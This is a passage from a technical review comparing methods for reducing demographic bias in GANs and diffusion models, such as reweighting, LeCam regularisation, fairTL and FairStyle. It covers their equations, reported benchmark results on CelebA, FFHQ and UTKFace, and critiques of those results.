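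Some of these reference sets are also fairly large. The biased 90/10 set has about 6,750 men. A reference set a quarter as large has about 8,440, and a full-size one has five times as many men as the biased set. Anyone who could collect that many balanced photographs would have less need of the method, so the 10% reference set, with about 3,380 men, is the most relevant test of the four.

The experiments also had the advantage that Choi and colleagues drew both sets from CelebA and used its attribute labels to set the share of each group. The men in one set therefore look like the men in the other, as the theorem assumes. In practice, the reference photographs might come from another source, with different cameras, lighting and backgrounds. A classifier could then separate the sets by those features, and the weights would favour images in the biased set whose lighting matches the reference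 photographs over images of the underrepresented group. I know of no reason to expect a GAN trained with those weights to be balanced by gender.

### Variety and quality within the boosted group

Besides FID's tendency to favour uncorrected models, Choi and colleagues report less variety within the group that the weights boost. This fits the arithmetic above, since half of the loss depends on a tenth of the biased images. They also warn that the classifier may miss some differences between the two sets. The weights would leave those differences uncorrected, and without group labels nobody would find out from the weights alone.

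Vérine and colleagues proved that for almost any overall level of error, there is a model that has perfectly balanced output but concentrates its error on one group. They then tested whether reweighting evens out quality across groups, using two versions of a diffusion model trained on FFHQ. They measured precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

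Reweighting narrowed the recall gap between men and women from 4.2 to 2.3 percentage points in one version and from 4.4 to 3.0 in the other. The precision gap hardly changed in the first version (2.0 to 1.8) but shrank from 2.1 to 0.8 in the second. The difference in FID between the groups grew from 0.34 to 0.44 in the first version and almost vanished in the second. An alternative that always trains on whichever group has the higher loss left smaller precision and recall gaps in both versions, between 0.1 and 1.1 points. Part of that reduction came from worse results for the better-served group, whose recall fell from 91.7% to 86.6% in the first version.

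### Overconfident weights

The classifier is the weakest part of the method when reference images are scarce. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) directly examined the weights it assigns, using a biased set of FFHQ images that was 80% women and a reference set an eighth as large. Under the theorem's assumptions, no weight should be below 0.625, but the classifier gave more than 75% of the images in the biased set a weight below 0.01.

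Such a classifier is far too confident about which set each image came from. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a known problem in estimating density ratios, where the error grows as the two distributions differ more and as the samples get smaller. As a result, most of the biased set has almost no effect on training, which comes close to training on the reference set alone.

Their results for diffusion models show this. They computed FID against a full balanced dataset, so the score reflects balance as well as image quality. In a setting with 90% women and a reference set only 1.25% as large as the biased set, the model trained on the reference set alone scored 12.69. Reweighting improved this only to 11.68, while pooling the data without weights gave 8.59. With a reference set ten times as large, reweighting scored 5.60, slightly better than pooling at 5.75.

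Kim and colleagues repair the estimate by adding noise to the images before the classifier compares them. Noise blurs the differences between the sets, so the classifier becomes less confident and its ratio more accurate. A diffusion model trains on noisy images anyway, and at each noise level $t$ it learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density. The scores of the two distributions differ by exactly the gradient of the log weight:

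$$\nabla\log p^t_{\text{ref}}(x_t) = \nabla\log p^t_{\text{bias}}(x_t)+\nabla\log w^t(x_t)$$

The method therefore uses the ratio twice, as a weight on the loss and as a correction to the score that the network is trained to match. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the correction. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, FID with a 5% reference set was 12.99 without either component, 13.27 with the weights alone, 11.62 with the correction alone and 11.51 with both.

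On CelebA with its natural imbalance and a 5% reference set, a classifier measured the following shares in the output. The last column is FD from a uniform split, calculated from those shares.

| Training | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 0.245 |
| Weights from clean images | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 0.148 |
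| Weights and correction from noisy images | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 0.091 |
| Reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 0.083 |

Ordinary reweighting cut FD by 40%, similar to its results on GANs, and the noisy version cut it by 63%. The model trained on the reference set alone was slightly more balanced than either. It also produced good images, with an FID of 2.82 compared with 2.40 for the noisy version. This is presumably because 5% of CelebA is still around 10,000 photographs.

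### Replacing the weights with a second discriminator

Um and Suh keep the two sets but do without weights. They leave the biased images as they are and add a penalty for the distance between the generator's output and the reference set:

$$\min_G\;(1-\lambda)\,D_f(p_{\text{bias}}\,\|\,p_G)+\lambda\mu\,\Delta(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_G)$$

Here $D_f$ is the divergence that the GAN minimises in ordinary training, $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\mu$ is a further scaling factor. The second distance is the LeCam divergence:

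$$\Delta(p\,\|\,q) = 2-4\sum_x\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The LeCam divergence is 0 when two distributions are the same and 2 when they don't overlap. *Regularizing Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (Tseng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it into GAN training because it stays moderate when an estimated density ratio is extremely large or small, as happens with few images. For a BigGAN trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, the regularisation lowered FID from 48.1 to 35.2.

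One cannot calculate the divergence directly, so Um and Suh train a second discriminator, which compares generated images with reference images while the first compares them with biased ones. The best second discriminator is

$$D^*_{\text{ref}}(x) = \mu\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)-p_G(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_G(x)}$$

Its output always lies between $-\mu$ and $\mu$, which is the main difference from an importance weight. Suppose a classifier's confidence that an image belongs to the reference set rises from 0.99 to 0.999. With sets of equal size, an importance weight would rise from 99 to 999, but the fraction in this formula would rise only from 0.98 to 0.998. Um and Suh obtain this behaviour in training with a penalty that pulls the discriminator's scores for reference images towards its running average for generated images, and its scores for generated images towards its running average for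 reference images. Their proof covers a simpler version with one running average, but they used two because that worked better.

With correct weights, the optimum of the reweighted loss is exactly the reference distribution. Um and Suh's objective, which uses bounded scores, leads to a compromise between the biased and reference distributions, because its first term still rewards the generator for copying the biased set. For example, if the biased set had 10% men, the reference set had 50%, and both terms were LeCam divergences with equal weight, the optimal share of men would be about 28%. Raising $\lambda$ brings the output closer to balance, but in their experiments it also made the images worse.

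Um and Suh compared the methods on the 90/10 CelebA set, using BigGAN throughout. Each cell gives FD first and then FID for the men's images alone:

| Reference set | Pooled, equal weights | Reference set only | Choi and colleagues | Um and Suh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.495 / 12.0 | 0.093 / 23.8 | 0.065 / 20.7 | 0.037 / 11.5 |
| 10% | 0.554 / 12.7 | 0.115 / 32.3 | 0.104 / 25.7 | 0.039 / 14.5 |
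| 5% | 0.559 / 13.5 | 0.120 / 40.1 | 0.126 / 30.2 | 0.118 / 14.6 |
| 2.5% | 0.566 / 13.8 | 0.150 / 67.7 | 0.237 / 30.4 | 0.129 / 17.2 |
| 1% | 0.576 / 15.9 | 0.455 / 92.3 | 0.344 / 31.5 | 0.146 / 23.1 |

With a 1% reference set, about 675 photographs, these figures correspond to roughly 26% men under reweighting and 40% under the LeCam method. At 5% the two methods are almost equally balanced, and at 10% the shares are about 43% and 47%. The LeCam method's advantage in image quality is more consistent, since its FID for men is lower at every reference set size.

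The rerun of reweighting corrected more of the bias than the original experiments did, but it also lost more image quality. It cut FD by 87% with a 25% reference set and by 81% with a 10% one, compared with an original average of 49.3%. The men's FID rose from 12.0 to 20.7 and from 12.7 to 25.7, respectively, whereas Choi and colleagues had found only a small loss of quality. Part of the difference in quality loss may come from the measure, because an overall FID can hide a loss within one group. The strength of the correction evidently depends a good deal on the implementation.

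Um and Suh averaged their own results over five training runs but do not mention doing the same for the baselines, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They also found that their evaluation was often sensitive to the accuracy of the attribute classifier, so classifier errors could affect the size of every gain in FD reported here.

Um and Suh also tried replacing the LeCam divergence with four other distances, using a 10% reference set. All four gave better balance than reweighting, with an FD between 0.047 and 0.087 against 0.104. They also gave a lower FID for men, between 17.8 and 25.3 against 25.7. Much of the gain in balance therefore comes from the second discriminator rather than from LeCam itself. LeCam had the lowest FD, 0.039, but the Wasserstein distance came close at 0.047, and its results varied by 0.033. LeCam's benefit is clearer in image quality, where its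 FID for men was 14.5 and the next best distance gave 17.8.

Reweighting did less well on two smaller datasets, both 90% white. On UTKFace, with about 10,000 biased images and a 25% reference set, it had an FD of 0.178 and an FID of 35.0 for the non-white minority. Training on the 2,500 reference images alone gave almost the same FID, 35.7, and nearly perfect balance, with an FD of 0.007. The LeCam method had an FD of 0.072 and a much better FID of 20.6. On FairFace, reweighting again had the worst balance of the three, with an FD of 0.213, compared with 0.078 for the LeCam method and 0.009 for the reference set alone. But its images of the minority were better than those from the reference set alone.

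## Adapting a trained GAN on a small balanced set

Reweighting depends on a classifier that must learn how two sets of images differ, and a small reference set gives it few examples. Teo et al. found this classifier inaccurate and hard to train, so their method, fairTL, doesn't use one. They train a GAN normally on the biased and reference sets together, then continue training on the reference set alone. In the first stage the generator learns to generate varied, realistic faces, and the second stage corrects the share of each group.

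Let $G_s$ and $D_s$ be the generator and discriminator at the end of the first stage. The second stage starts from copies of them, $G_t$ and $D_t$, and keeps the same loss but takes its real images only from the reference set:

$$\min_{G_t}\max_{D_t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\log D_t(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}[\log(1-D_t(G_t(z)))]$$

With unlimited reference images, the optimum is $p_{\text{ref}}$, the same as for reweighting with perfect weights. The latent prior does not change, so training has to move the boundary between the groups in latent space. In the earlier example, where a Gaussian code above 1.28 gives a man's face, the threshold would move towards 0. Teo et al. give the same latent codes to a generator before and after adaptation, and some women's faces become men's while pose and race stay the same.

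Adapting a GAN on a small reference set risks mode collapse. A reference set 2.5% as large as the 90/10 CelebA set has only about 1,700 photographs, few enough for a discriminator to memorise. Once it has, it rejects any face that does not closely resemble one of them. The generator then does best by producing near-copies of a few reference faces, and it loses the variety it learned in the first stage.

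### How fairTL++ protects what the GAN has learned

FairTL++ adds two safeguards to the second stage. One is to temporarily freeze part of the discriminator. To choose which layers to freeze, Teo et al. ran the adaptation with a large reference set, where training is stable, and measured how much each layer's weights changed. Only the two discriminator layers closest to the image changed little, which suggests that they detect general features largely unrelated to the sensitive attribute. Freezing more layers made the images worse. When these two stayed frozen for the whole second stage, the generator began to output noise, so fairTL++ unfreezes them after a limited number of epochs.

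The other safeguard is a frozen copy of the old discriminator $D_s$, which continues to score the generator's images:

$$\min_{G_t}\max_{D_t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\log D_t(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D_t(G_t(z)))]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D_s(G_t(z)))]$$

Teo et al. set $\lambda=0.6$, which gives the new discriminator slightly more influence than the old one.

Although $D_s$ learned from biased data, it can be kept because it scores each image separately and by a fixed rule. A rise in the share of men therefore does not change the score of any image. If the first stage had reached its optimum, $D_s$ would give every realistic face a score of one half, whatever its group, and the optimum of the whole loss would still be the reference distribution. Um and Suh's method also has two discriminators, but the one that compares images with the biased set keeps learning,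 so it pulls the group shares back towards those of that set.

The generator can also exploit $D_s$ because $D_s$ is fixed. If the generator were trained against $D_s$ alone, it would do best by producing only the image that $D_s$ scores highest. This fits Teo et al.'s observation that small values of $\lambda$ made training unstable and large ones left too little feedback on image quality.

### Results against reweighting

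Teo et al. ran Choi and colleagues' published code on BigGAN and extended the comparison to reference sets of 5% and 2.5%, smaller than any in the original experiments. They computed FID against a balanced sample of CelebA. Each cell gives FD first and then FID:

| Groups | Reference set | Reweighting | fairTL | fairTL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 90/10 | 25% | 0.090 / 19.2 | 0.087 / 14.2 | 0.010 / 9.0 |
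| Gender, 90/10 | 10% | 0.107 / 20.4 | 0.105 / 20.0 | 0.062 / 10.7 |
| Gender, 90/10 | 5% | 0.167 / 23.0 | 0.107 / 23.0 | 0.035 / 20.1 |
| Gender, 90/10 | 2.5% | 0.246 / 25.8 | 0.130 / 23.6 | 0.092 / 20.7 |
| Gender and black hair | 25% | 0.142 / 14.6 | 0.113 / 12.0 | 0.016 / 10.5 |
| Gender and black hair | 10% | 0.116 / 16.9 | 0.115 / 13.1 | 0.090 / 11.4 |
| Gender and black hair | 5% | 0.135 / 19.4 | 0.118 / 13.3 | 0.086 / 12.0 |
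| Gender and black hair | 2.5% | 0.144 / 22.8 | 0.138 / 14.0 | 0.101 / 13.2 |

With the smallest reference set, the gender results correspond to about 33% men under reweighting, 41% under fairTL and 43% under fairTL++. With the 10% and 25% sets, reweighting and plain fairTL are equally balanced, differing by far less than the reported spread of about 0.02. Plain fairTL therefore improves gender balance over reweighting only when reference images are scarce.

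The reweighting figures are credible because Um and Suh's separate rerun on the same kind of data gave nearly the same FD at 10% and 2.5%. They also trained a GAN from scratch on the reference set alone. At these sizes, it was only slightly less balanced than fairTL, but its images were far worse. Nearly all of fairTL's balance therefore comes from the reference set, while pre-training in the first stage accounts for its image quality.

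The safeguards in fairTL++ improve image quality least when the reference set is small, which is when the risk of mode collapse is greatest. On the gender task, they lower FID from 20.0 to 10.7 with a 10% reference set, but only from 23.0 to 20.1 with a 5% set. Balance improves at every size, though the FD of 0.035 at 5% has a spread of 0.034. Teo et al. report that each safeguard also helps by itself, but their tables give results only for the two together, so the size of each contribution is unclear.

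The four-group task is narrow because the imbalance in its biased set is almost entirely in hair colour. The set contains equal numbers of men and women, but only about 15% of the people have black hair. It has an FD of 0.353, so all three methods remove more than half of the imbalance. Most of the gain in image quality comes from plain fairTL, and the safeguards add little.

On UTKFace, where 90% of the biased set is white, the gap is wider. With a 10% reference set, reweighting had an FD of 0.205 and an FID of 39.0, compared with 0.039 and 22.9 for fairTL and 0.003 and 21.2 for fairTL++. These FDs correspond to about 36%, 47% and almost exactly 50% non-white faces, respectively. Errors in the attribute classifier could account for part of any of these differences, and the reported spreads do not rule that out.

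### Correcting a released model

Reweighting requires the biased training images, but FairTL can skip its first stage and start from a GAN that someone else has trained. This saves most of the computation and lets people without the original data use the method. Teo et al. tested this on the released StyleGAN2 for FFHQ, with a separate balanced reference set for each of five attributes. At 2.5% of FFHQ, each set would have about 1,750 photographs.

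| Attribute | FD, released model | FD, fairTL | FD, fairTL++ | FID, released model | FID, fairTL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.102 | 0.088 | 0.067 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Black hair | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Young | 0.277 | 0.093 | 0.056 | 24.6 | 11.8 |
| Smiling | 0.168 | 0.098 | 0.061 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Moustache | 0.376 | 0.096 | 0.025 | 19.8 | 11.7 |

The gender correction is small, from about 43% men to 45%. Balance improved much more for age and moustaches, the two most unbalanced attributes. FID also fell most for these two, but it was again measured against balanced photographs, so part of the fall reflects the new proportions rather than better pictures.

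This test favours the method because the reference photographs come from FFHQ, StyleGAN2's training set, and so have the same cropping, lighting and image quality. Someone without access to the training data would have to collect photographs elsewhere, and in the second stage the generator would learn their lighting and backgrounds as well as their group proportions.

Balancing one attribute can also unbalance another. Suppose only men have moustaches, 42% of the faces are men's and 23% have moustaches. If half the faces in a reference set had moustaches and the set was otherwise typical of FFHQ, about 62% of its faces would be men's. Adapting the GAN to this set would replace a moderate shortage of men with a larger surplus, unless the set was also balanced for gender.

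Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2024) extended the work in a journal version, *FairTL*, which also measures the biases of several leading GANs. It keeps the frozen discriminator but now describes the other safeguard as "aligned feature adaptation", which adapts only the parameters specific to the sensitive attribute. The paper now says both are meant to improve the diversity of the samples.

### Editing a few numbers inside StyleGAN2

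Adapting every weight may be unnecessary if the generator already has an internal control for the attribute. *FairStyle* (Karakas, Dirik and colleagues, 2022) looks for such controls in StyleGAN2. The network first converts $z$ into the intermediate code $w$, and further layers then turn $w$ into several thousand numbers called style channels, each of which scales one feature of the image. Some channels mainly affect one visible property, such as glasses.

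To find the right channel, they generate 128 style codes. For each code, they change one channel at a time, producing one image with 10 added to the channel and another with 10 subtracted. An attribute classifier scores both images, and they choose the channel with the largest average difference between the two scores. They then permanently modify the generator by adding a single constant $c$ to that channel for every image. Gradient descent adjusts $c$ until batches of 128 images are as close to an even split as possible, measured by KL divergence from uniform. The procedure takes 2.25 minutes on average, and 4.2 minutes for combinations of attributes.

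A constant shift also moves the faces already in the smaller group, so it changes the mix within each group, as moving the centre of the Gaussian did in the earlier example. If high values meant heavy beards, the output would have more men, and a higher proportion of the men would have beards.

Nor can constants separate attributes that go together. Karakas and colleagues' classifiers found glasses on about 36% of the men and 9% of the women in StyleGAN2's output. Pushing everyone towards glasses by the same amount raises both figures and leaves a gap between them. For two attributes with channels $s_1$ and $s_2$, they therefore let the shift in each channel depend on the value of the other:

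$$b_1 = x_2\,\frac{s_2-\bar s_2}{\hat\sigma_2}+y_2,\qquad b_2 = x_1\,\frac{s_1-\bar s_1}{\hat\sigma_1}+y_1$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\hat\sigma$ are a channel's mean and standard deviation, and gradient descent learns the four numbers $x_1,x_2,y_1,y_2$. A suitable $x_1$ pushes faces that score as female more strongly towards glasses. KL fell from 0.250 to 0.0002 for gender and glasses, from 0.279 to 0.026 for age and gender, and from 0.384 to 0.016 for age and glasses.

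The results for single attributes are implausibly good. In samples of 10,000 images, Karakas and colleagues report a KL of exactly 0 for glasses, and values between 0.00000008 and 0.00000032 for age, smiling and gender, which means each group was within four images of 5,000. Even a perfectly balanced generator would usually miss by 40 or 50, as a fair coin does in 10,000 tosses, and the probability of four results this close is about one in a million. Perhaps they tuned the shift on the same latent codes they later used for counting. A fresh sample may still be close to balance, but the reported margin over Tan and colleagues' method is unreliable. That method was already within about 3 percentage points of an even split on each of these attributes.

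For race they had no ready-made classifiers, so they used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. An image counts as showing a Black person if it matches a prompt saying so better than it matches an opposite prompt. KL for "Black" fell from 0.603 to 0.000008. However, all six "before" values in this test, for FFHQ and for StyleGAN2, are identical to those that Tan and colleagues published, so the comparison appears to use one set of classifiers before the edit and another after it. CLIP also both guided the edit and measured the outcome. The targets are incompatible, because a single model cannot produce half Black, half Asian and half white faces. Equal shares of several racial groups would require a joint target, which these experiments do not include.

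Image quality barely changed. FID rose from 14.11 to 14.72, and a small increase is expected when the output moves away from the proportions of the training set. The method needs a classifier for each attribute and works only on generators with style channels.

### Retraining on the model's own balanced samples

Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions*, assume even less, with no training data or reference set, only a biased generator and a classifier that recognises the groups. They use the generator to make a balanced dataset, then train a new GAN of the same design on it.

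Rejection sampling could supply that dataset, but at the rate the same team reported for rare groups, 12 hours per 1,000 images, 50,000 images would take 25 days. So they use rejection only to find a starting code for each group, then search outwards from it. The search makes several small random changes to a code and keeps those that lead further from the starting point. If the classifier still assigns the resulting image to the group, the search saves that code and repeats from there. For FFHQ, they generated 13.5 million images of 50,000 synthetic identities covering six racial groups, with variations in pose, expression and lighting.

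They also add a penalty to the GAN loss whenever a group's share of a training batch falls below its target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{StyleGAN}}+\sum_{d}\lambda_d\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{1}{|D|}-\hat p_d\right)$$

where $|D|$ is the number of groups, $\hat p_d$ is the share that the classifier assigns to group $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is larger for rarer groups. As published, the algorithm computes $\hat p_d$ by counting hard labels. A small change to an image almost never changes its label, so the gradient of this penalty is zero nearly everywhere and gives the generator no direction in which to improve. Unless the code replaces the count with something smoother, the penalty should have little effect.

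| Training on FFHQ | FD, six groups | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary StyleGAN2 | 0.453 | 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Reweighted by classifier labels | 0.459 | 5.1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Old model, fine-tuned on synthetic data | 0.102 | 23.8 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| New model, synthetic data | 0.099 | 24.5 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| New model, synthetic data and penalty | 0.095 | 27.2 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

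With six groups, an FD of 0.453 means that a typical group's share is about 18 percentage points away from its 16.7% target. At 0.095, the typical gap is 4 points. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the synthetic data. Adding the penalty to either the new model or the original one changed FD by less than the margin of error.

Reweighting had no effect here, even though the weights were computed from group labels, which avoids the difficult task of estimating a density ratio. If the labels are correct, these weights match those in Choi and colleagues' theorem. Reweighting worked in two other teams' experiments, so the failure may be due to this implementation.

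The large rise in FID is hard to interpret because Jain, Memon and Togelius had only the unbalanced FFHQ as a reference set. They argue that FID is unsuitable in such cases. The FID between real FFHQ photographs of different racial groups ranges from 12 to 60, while the FID between two separate sets of photographs of white people is 1.76. Quality measures that need no reference set mostly changed little, and one for faces improved slightly, from 0.550 to 0.574.

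That argument explains much of the FID but not the drop in recall from 0.43 to 0.10. Most FFHQ photographs show white people, whom the new model still generates, so recall should not have fallen this far if the model had kept the original variety among white faces. The higher precision and lower recall resemble the effect of truncation.

A second experiment avoids the reference problem by measuring everything against the full, balanced CIFAR-10 set of 50,000 images. Jain, Memon and Togelius made an unbalanced version with 20,431 images, in which the rarest class has a tenth as many images as the most common. Rebalancing cut FD from 0.228 to 0.028, level with a GAN trained on the balanced set, and FID from 11.1 to 6.3, compared with 4.4 for that GAN. But recall again fell, from 0.44 to 0.39, while the GAN trained on balanced data reached 0.57. The method can therefore balance the classes without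 adding the variety that the missing photographs would have provided.

The paper acknowledges that repeated training on generated data makes models lose the rare parts of a distribution, but considers the risk small because its method does this only once. The recall figures suggest that even one round noticeably reduces variety. Fine-tuning the old model gave almost the same balance as the full method and kept more variety, so it looks like the better choice when the old discriminator is available. With either method, images the classifier mislabels end up in the training data. If it labels tanned white faces as Indian, the new generator will learn to produce them as part of its Indian share, and the same classifier will count them as correct.

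### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later results add to the concern about variety in rare groups. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) trained class-conditional StyleGANs on an unbalanced CIFAR-10 and found mode collapse specifically in the rare classes. A variant designed to use data more efficiently instead produced images of common classes when given a rare class as input. A search for balanced samples would find many near-copies in the rare classes of the first model and few genuine examples of those classes in the second.

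*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) instead uses a training penalty on the squared distance between the group statistics of generated images and those of the real data. This discourages amplifying an imbalance, but if 4% of the training faces were Black, the penalty would be lowest when 4% of the generated faces were Black. Replacing the real statistics with equal shares would turn the penalty into the square of FD.

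In medical imaging, some researchers still use GANs but leave the trained generator unchanged, while others use diffusion models. Uwaeze, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Counterfactual Augmentation for Bias Mitigation*, use a StyleGAN3-based network to produce versions of each chest X-ray with the patient's age or sex changed. They do this by changing the image's latent code while preserving the signs of disease. *FairGen* (2026) trains a diffusion model to add images for underrepresented combinations of a sensitive attribute and a disease.

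*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) addresses demographic combinations that are missing from the training data. A medical dataset may include elderly, Asian and female patients but no elderly Asian woman with a particular disease, so reweighting and oversampling have no examples to use. CompDiff changes how a diffusion model represents demographic attributes so that it can compose the missing group from groups in the data. Among the GAN methods, model rebalancing cannot begin unless the old generator produces at least one example of the group. FairTL could learn the group, but only from the few photographs in its reference set.

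## Training GANs to produce fair data for classifiers

A generator that produces equal numbers of men and women can still produce labels that depend on gender. In CelebA, roughly 65% of the women and 25% of the men are labeled "attractive", so a classifier trained on such faces will use gender as a cue. Some researchers have therefore built generators whose labels are independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender. They usually test these generators by training a classifier on the generated data and running it on real data.

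Two gaps between the groups matter here. For a prediction $\hat y$, a true label $y$ and a sensitive attribute $a$, they are

$$\Delta_{\text{parity}} = \big|\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=1)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=0)\big|$$

$$\Delta_{\text{opp}} = \big|\Pr(\hat y=0\mid y=1,a=1)-\Pr(\hat y=0\mid y=1,a=0)\big|$$

The parity gap is the difference between groups in how often they get a positive prediction. The opportunity gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier misses people whose true label is positive.

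### FairGAN and tables of personal data

*FairGAN* (Xu, Yuan et al., 2018) uses the UCI Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records of people's sex, income and other attributes. The label is whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Generating realistic records and assigning the sex in each one at random is an easy way to break the link between sex and income, but a classifier can still discriminate through columns such as occupation, which carry information about a person's real sex.

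FairGAN therefore changes the other columns too. Its generator takes noise and a value of $a$, and outputs a record $x$ with a label $y$. One discriminator compares generated triples $(x,y,a)$ with real ones. A second discriminator sees only the generated $x$ and $y$ and tries to guess $a$, while the generator tries to make that impossible. With the best possible discriminators, the generator minimises, up to a constant,

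$$2\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{data}}(x,y,a)\,\|\,p_G(x,y,a)\big)+2\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_G(x,y\mid a{=}1)\,\|\,p_G(x,y\mid a{=}0)\big)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If men and women differ in the real data, the two terms cannot both reach zero, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between them.

The results for a linear classifier, tested on real people, were as follows:

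| Training data | Gap between the sexes in the data's labels | Parity gap on real people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 19.9 points | 17.8 points | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 18.0 | 17.1 | 83.6% |
| GAN with sex assigned at random | 0.3 | 15.8 | 83.4% |
| FairGAN | 4.1 | 4.6 | 82.2% |

Random assignment makes the dataset look fair but barely changes the classifier. FairGAN removes about three quarters of the parity gap and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Its results are unstable, however, with the gap having a standard deviation of 4.2 points across five synthetic datasets, almost as large as its average.

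Xu and colleagues did not compare FairGAN with reweighting the real records. They cite an earlier finding that such classical methods cannot remove discrimination through other columns, but did not test it.

### Fairness GAN and labelled images

Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness GAN*, applied the idea to images. Their generator also takes noise and a value of $a$, and it produces an image $x$ together with a label $y$. It minimises

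$$\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake}\mid x,y)]+\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake}\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}[\log P(a\mid x)]+\mathbb{E}[\log P(a\mid y)]$$

The first two terms reward realistic images and realistic image-label pairs. The third rewards images that clearly show the sensitive attribute, and the fourth rewards labels that do not reveal it. A second version aims at equal opportunity by multiplying the fourth term by $y$, so it applies only to positive labels.

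The fourth term, as published, is flawed because the network that predicts $a$ from $y$ is trained only on real data, in which people labelled attractive are more often women. The generator can lower this term most by labelling men attractive and women unattractive, which reverses the link instead of removing it. Only the pressure to generate realistic pairs discourages this. FairGAN avoids the problem because its second discriminator is trained on generated records and would detect a reversed link.

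With gender as the sensitive attribute, the classifiers performed as follows on real CelebA photographs. The parity gaps, like the 65% and 25% given above, are derived from the published error rates.

| Training data | Attractive women missed | Attractive men missed | Opportunity gap | Parity gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 12.1% | 42.2% | 30.1 points | 50 points | 20.2% |
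| Fairness GAN, parity version | 18.2% | 40.7% | 22.5 | 39 | 29.1% |
| Fairness GAN, opportunity version | 21.2% | 43.7% | 22.5 | 40 | 26.6% |

Sattigeri and colleagues report much smaller values for "demographic parity", 0.045 before and 0.026 after, but these are differences in error rates between the groups, and the gap in positive predictions remained large. The opportunity gap shrank mainly because the classifier missed more women. In the opportunity version, it also missed slightly more men.

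The higher error could come from the debiasing or from replacing photographs with small generated images. The experiment did not include a classifier trained on an ordinary GAN's output, which would have separated the two causes.

The method did worse on 1,501 pictures of footballers, labelled by whether the player received few cards from referees. The parity version raised the opportunity gap between players with darker and lighter skin from 1.5 to 19.5 points, and the error rose from 46% to 51%, no better than chance. Averaged faces also show that the generator made the two groups' skin tones more alike, so it changed the sensitive attribute in the images as well as its link to the label.

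### Paired images from an unmodified GAN

FairGAN and Fairness GAN need a new generator for each combination of label and sensitive attribute. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) instead uses one ordinary GAN, trained on CelebA, for every label. For each generated face, the method generates a second face with the other gender and the same target label, such as "smiling". Each pair has one man and one woman with the same label, so the label is independent of gender across all pairs.

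To find the partner, they first generate 10,000 faces and label them with ordinary image classifiers. They then fit two linear classifiers to the latent codes, one for the sensitive attribute and one for the target. These give each code $z$ the scores $w_a^\top z+b_a$ and $w_t^\top z+b_t$, where $w_a$ and $w_t$ have length 1. The partner $z'$ must have the opposite attribute score and the same target score:

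$$w_a^\top z'+b_a=-(w_a^\top z+b_a),\qquad w_t^\top z'=w_t^\top z$$

Many codes satisfy both conditions. The one closest to $z$ is

$$z'=z-2\,\frac{w_a^\top z+b_a}{1-(w_a^\top w_t)^2}\,\big(w_a-(w_a^\top w_t)\,w_t\big)$$

The last bracket is the part of the attribute direction at right angles to the target direction, so moving along it does not affect the target score. The fraction sets the distance so that the attribute score exactly changes sign.

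For example, suppose the attribute score is 1 and the two directions overlap with $w_a^\top w_t=0.6$. Moving the code 2 units along $w_a$ would flip the attribute but also lower the target score by 1.2. The formula instead moves the code 2.5 units in a corrected direction, which leaves the target score unchanged. If the overlap were 0.95, the distance would be 6.4 units, and a move that long is more likely to change other things in the picture.

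The ordinary classifier labels the first image in each pair, and the second image gets the same label. Ramaswamy and colleagues reason that the first image more often shows a common combination of gender and label, on which that classifier is more accurate. They add 160,000 pairs to the 162,770 real training photographs. The photographs make up a third of the combined set, so about a third of the original difference between men's and women's label rates remains.

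They trained a separate classifier for each of 26 CelebA attributes. Average precision (AP) measures accuracy across all decision thresholds. The difference in equality of opportunity (DEO) is the opportunity gap in percentage points. Bias amplification (BA) is positive when the predictions link an attribute to gender more strongly than the true labels do. Each cell gives the average for ordinary training, then for training with pairs:

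| Type of attribute | AP | DEO | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled consistently for both genders (14) | 83.9 → 83.0 | 16.7 → 13.9 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Labelled differently for men and women (6) | 78.6 → 77.8 | 25.7 → 23.4 | 2.3 → 1.6 |
| Labelled inconsistently (6) | 66.3 → 65.2 | 21.5 → 16.5 | 2.1 → 0.5 |

The gains are small compared with the error margins of about 4 to 5 points on DEO, although all three averages moved in the same direction. The partner images are essential, because when Ramaswamy and colleagues added only the first image of each pair, the classifiers became less fair than those trained on photographs alone.

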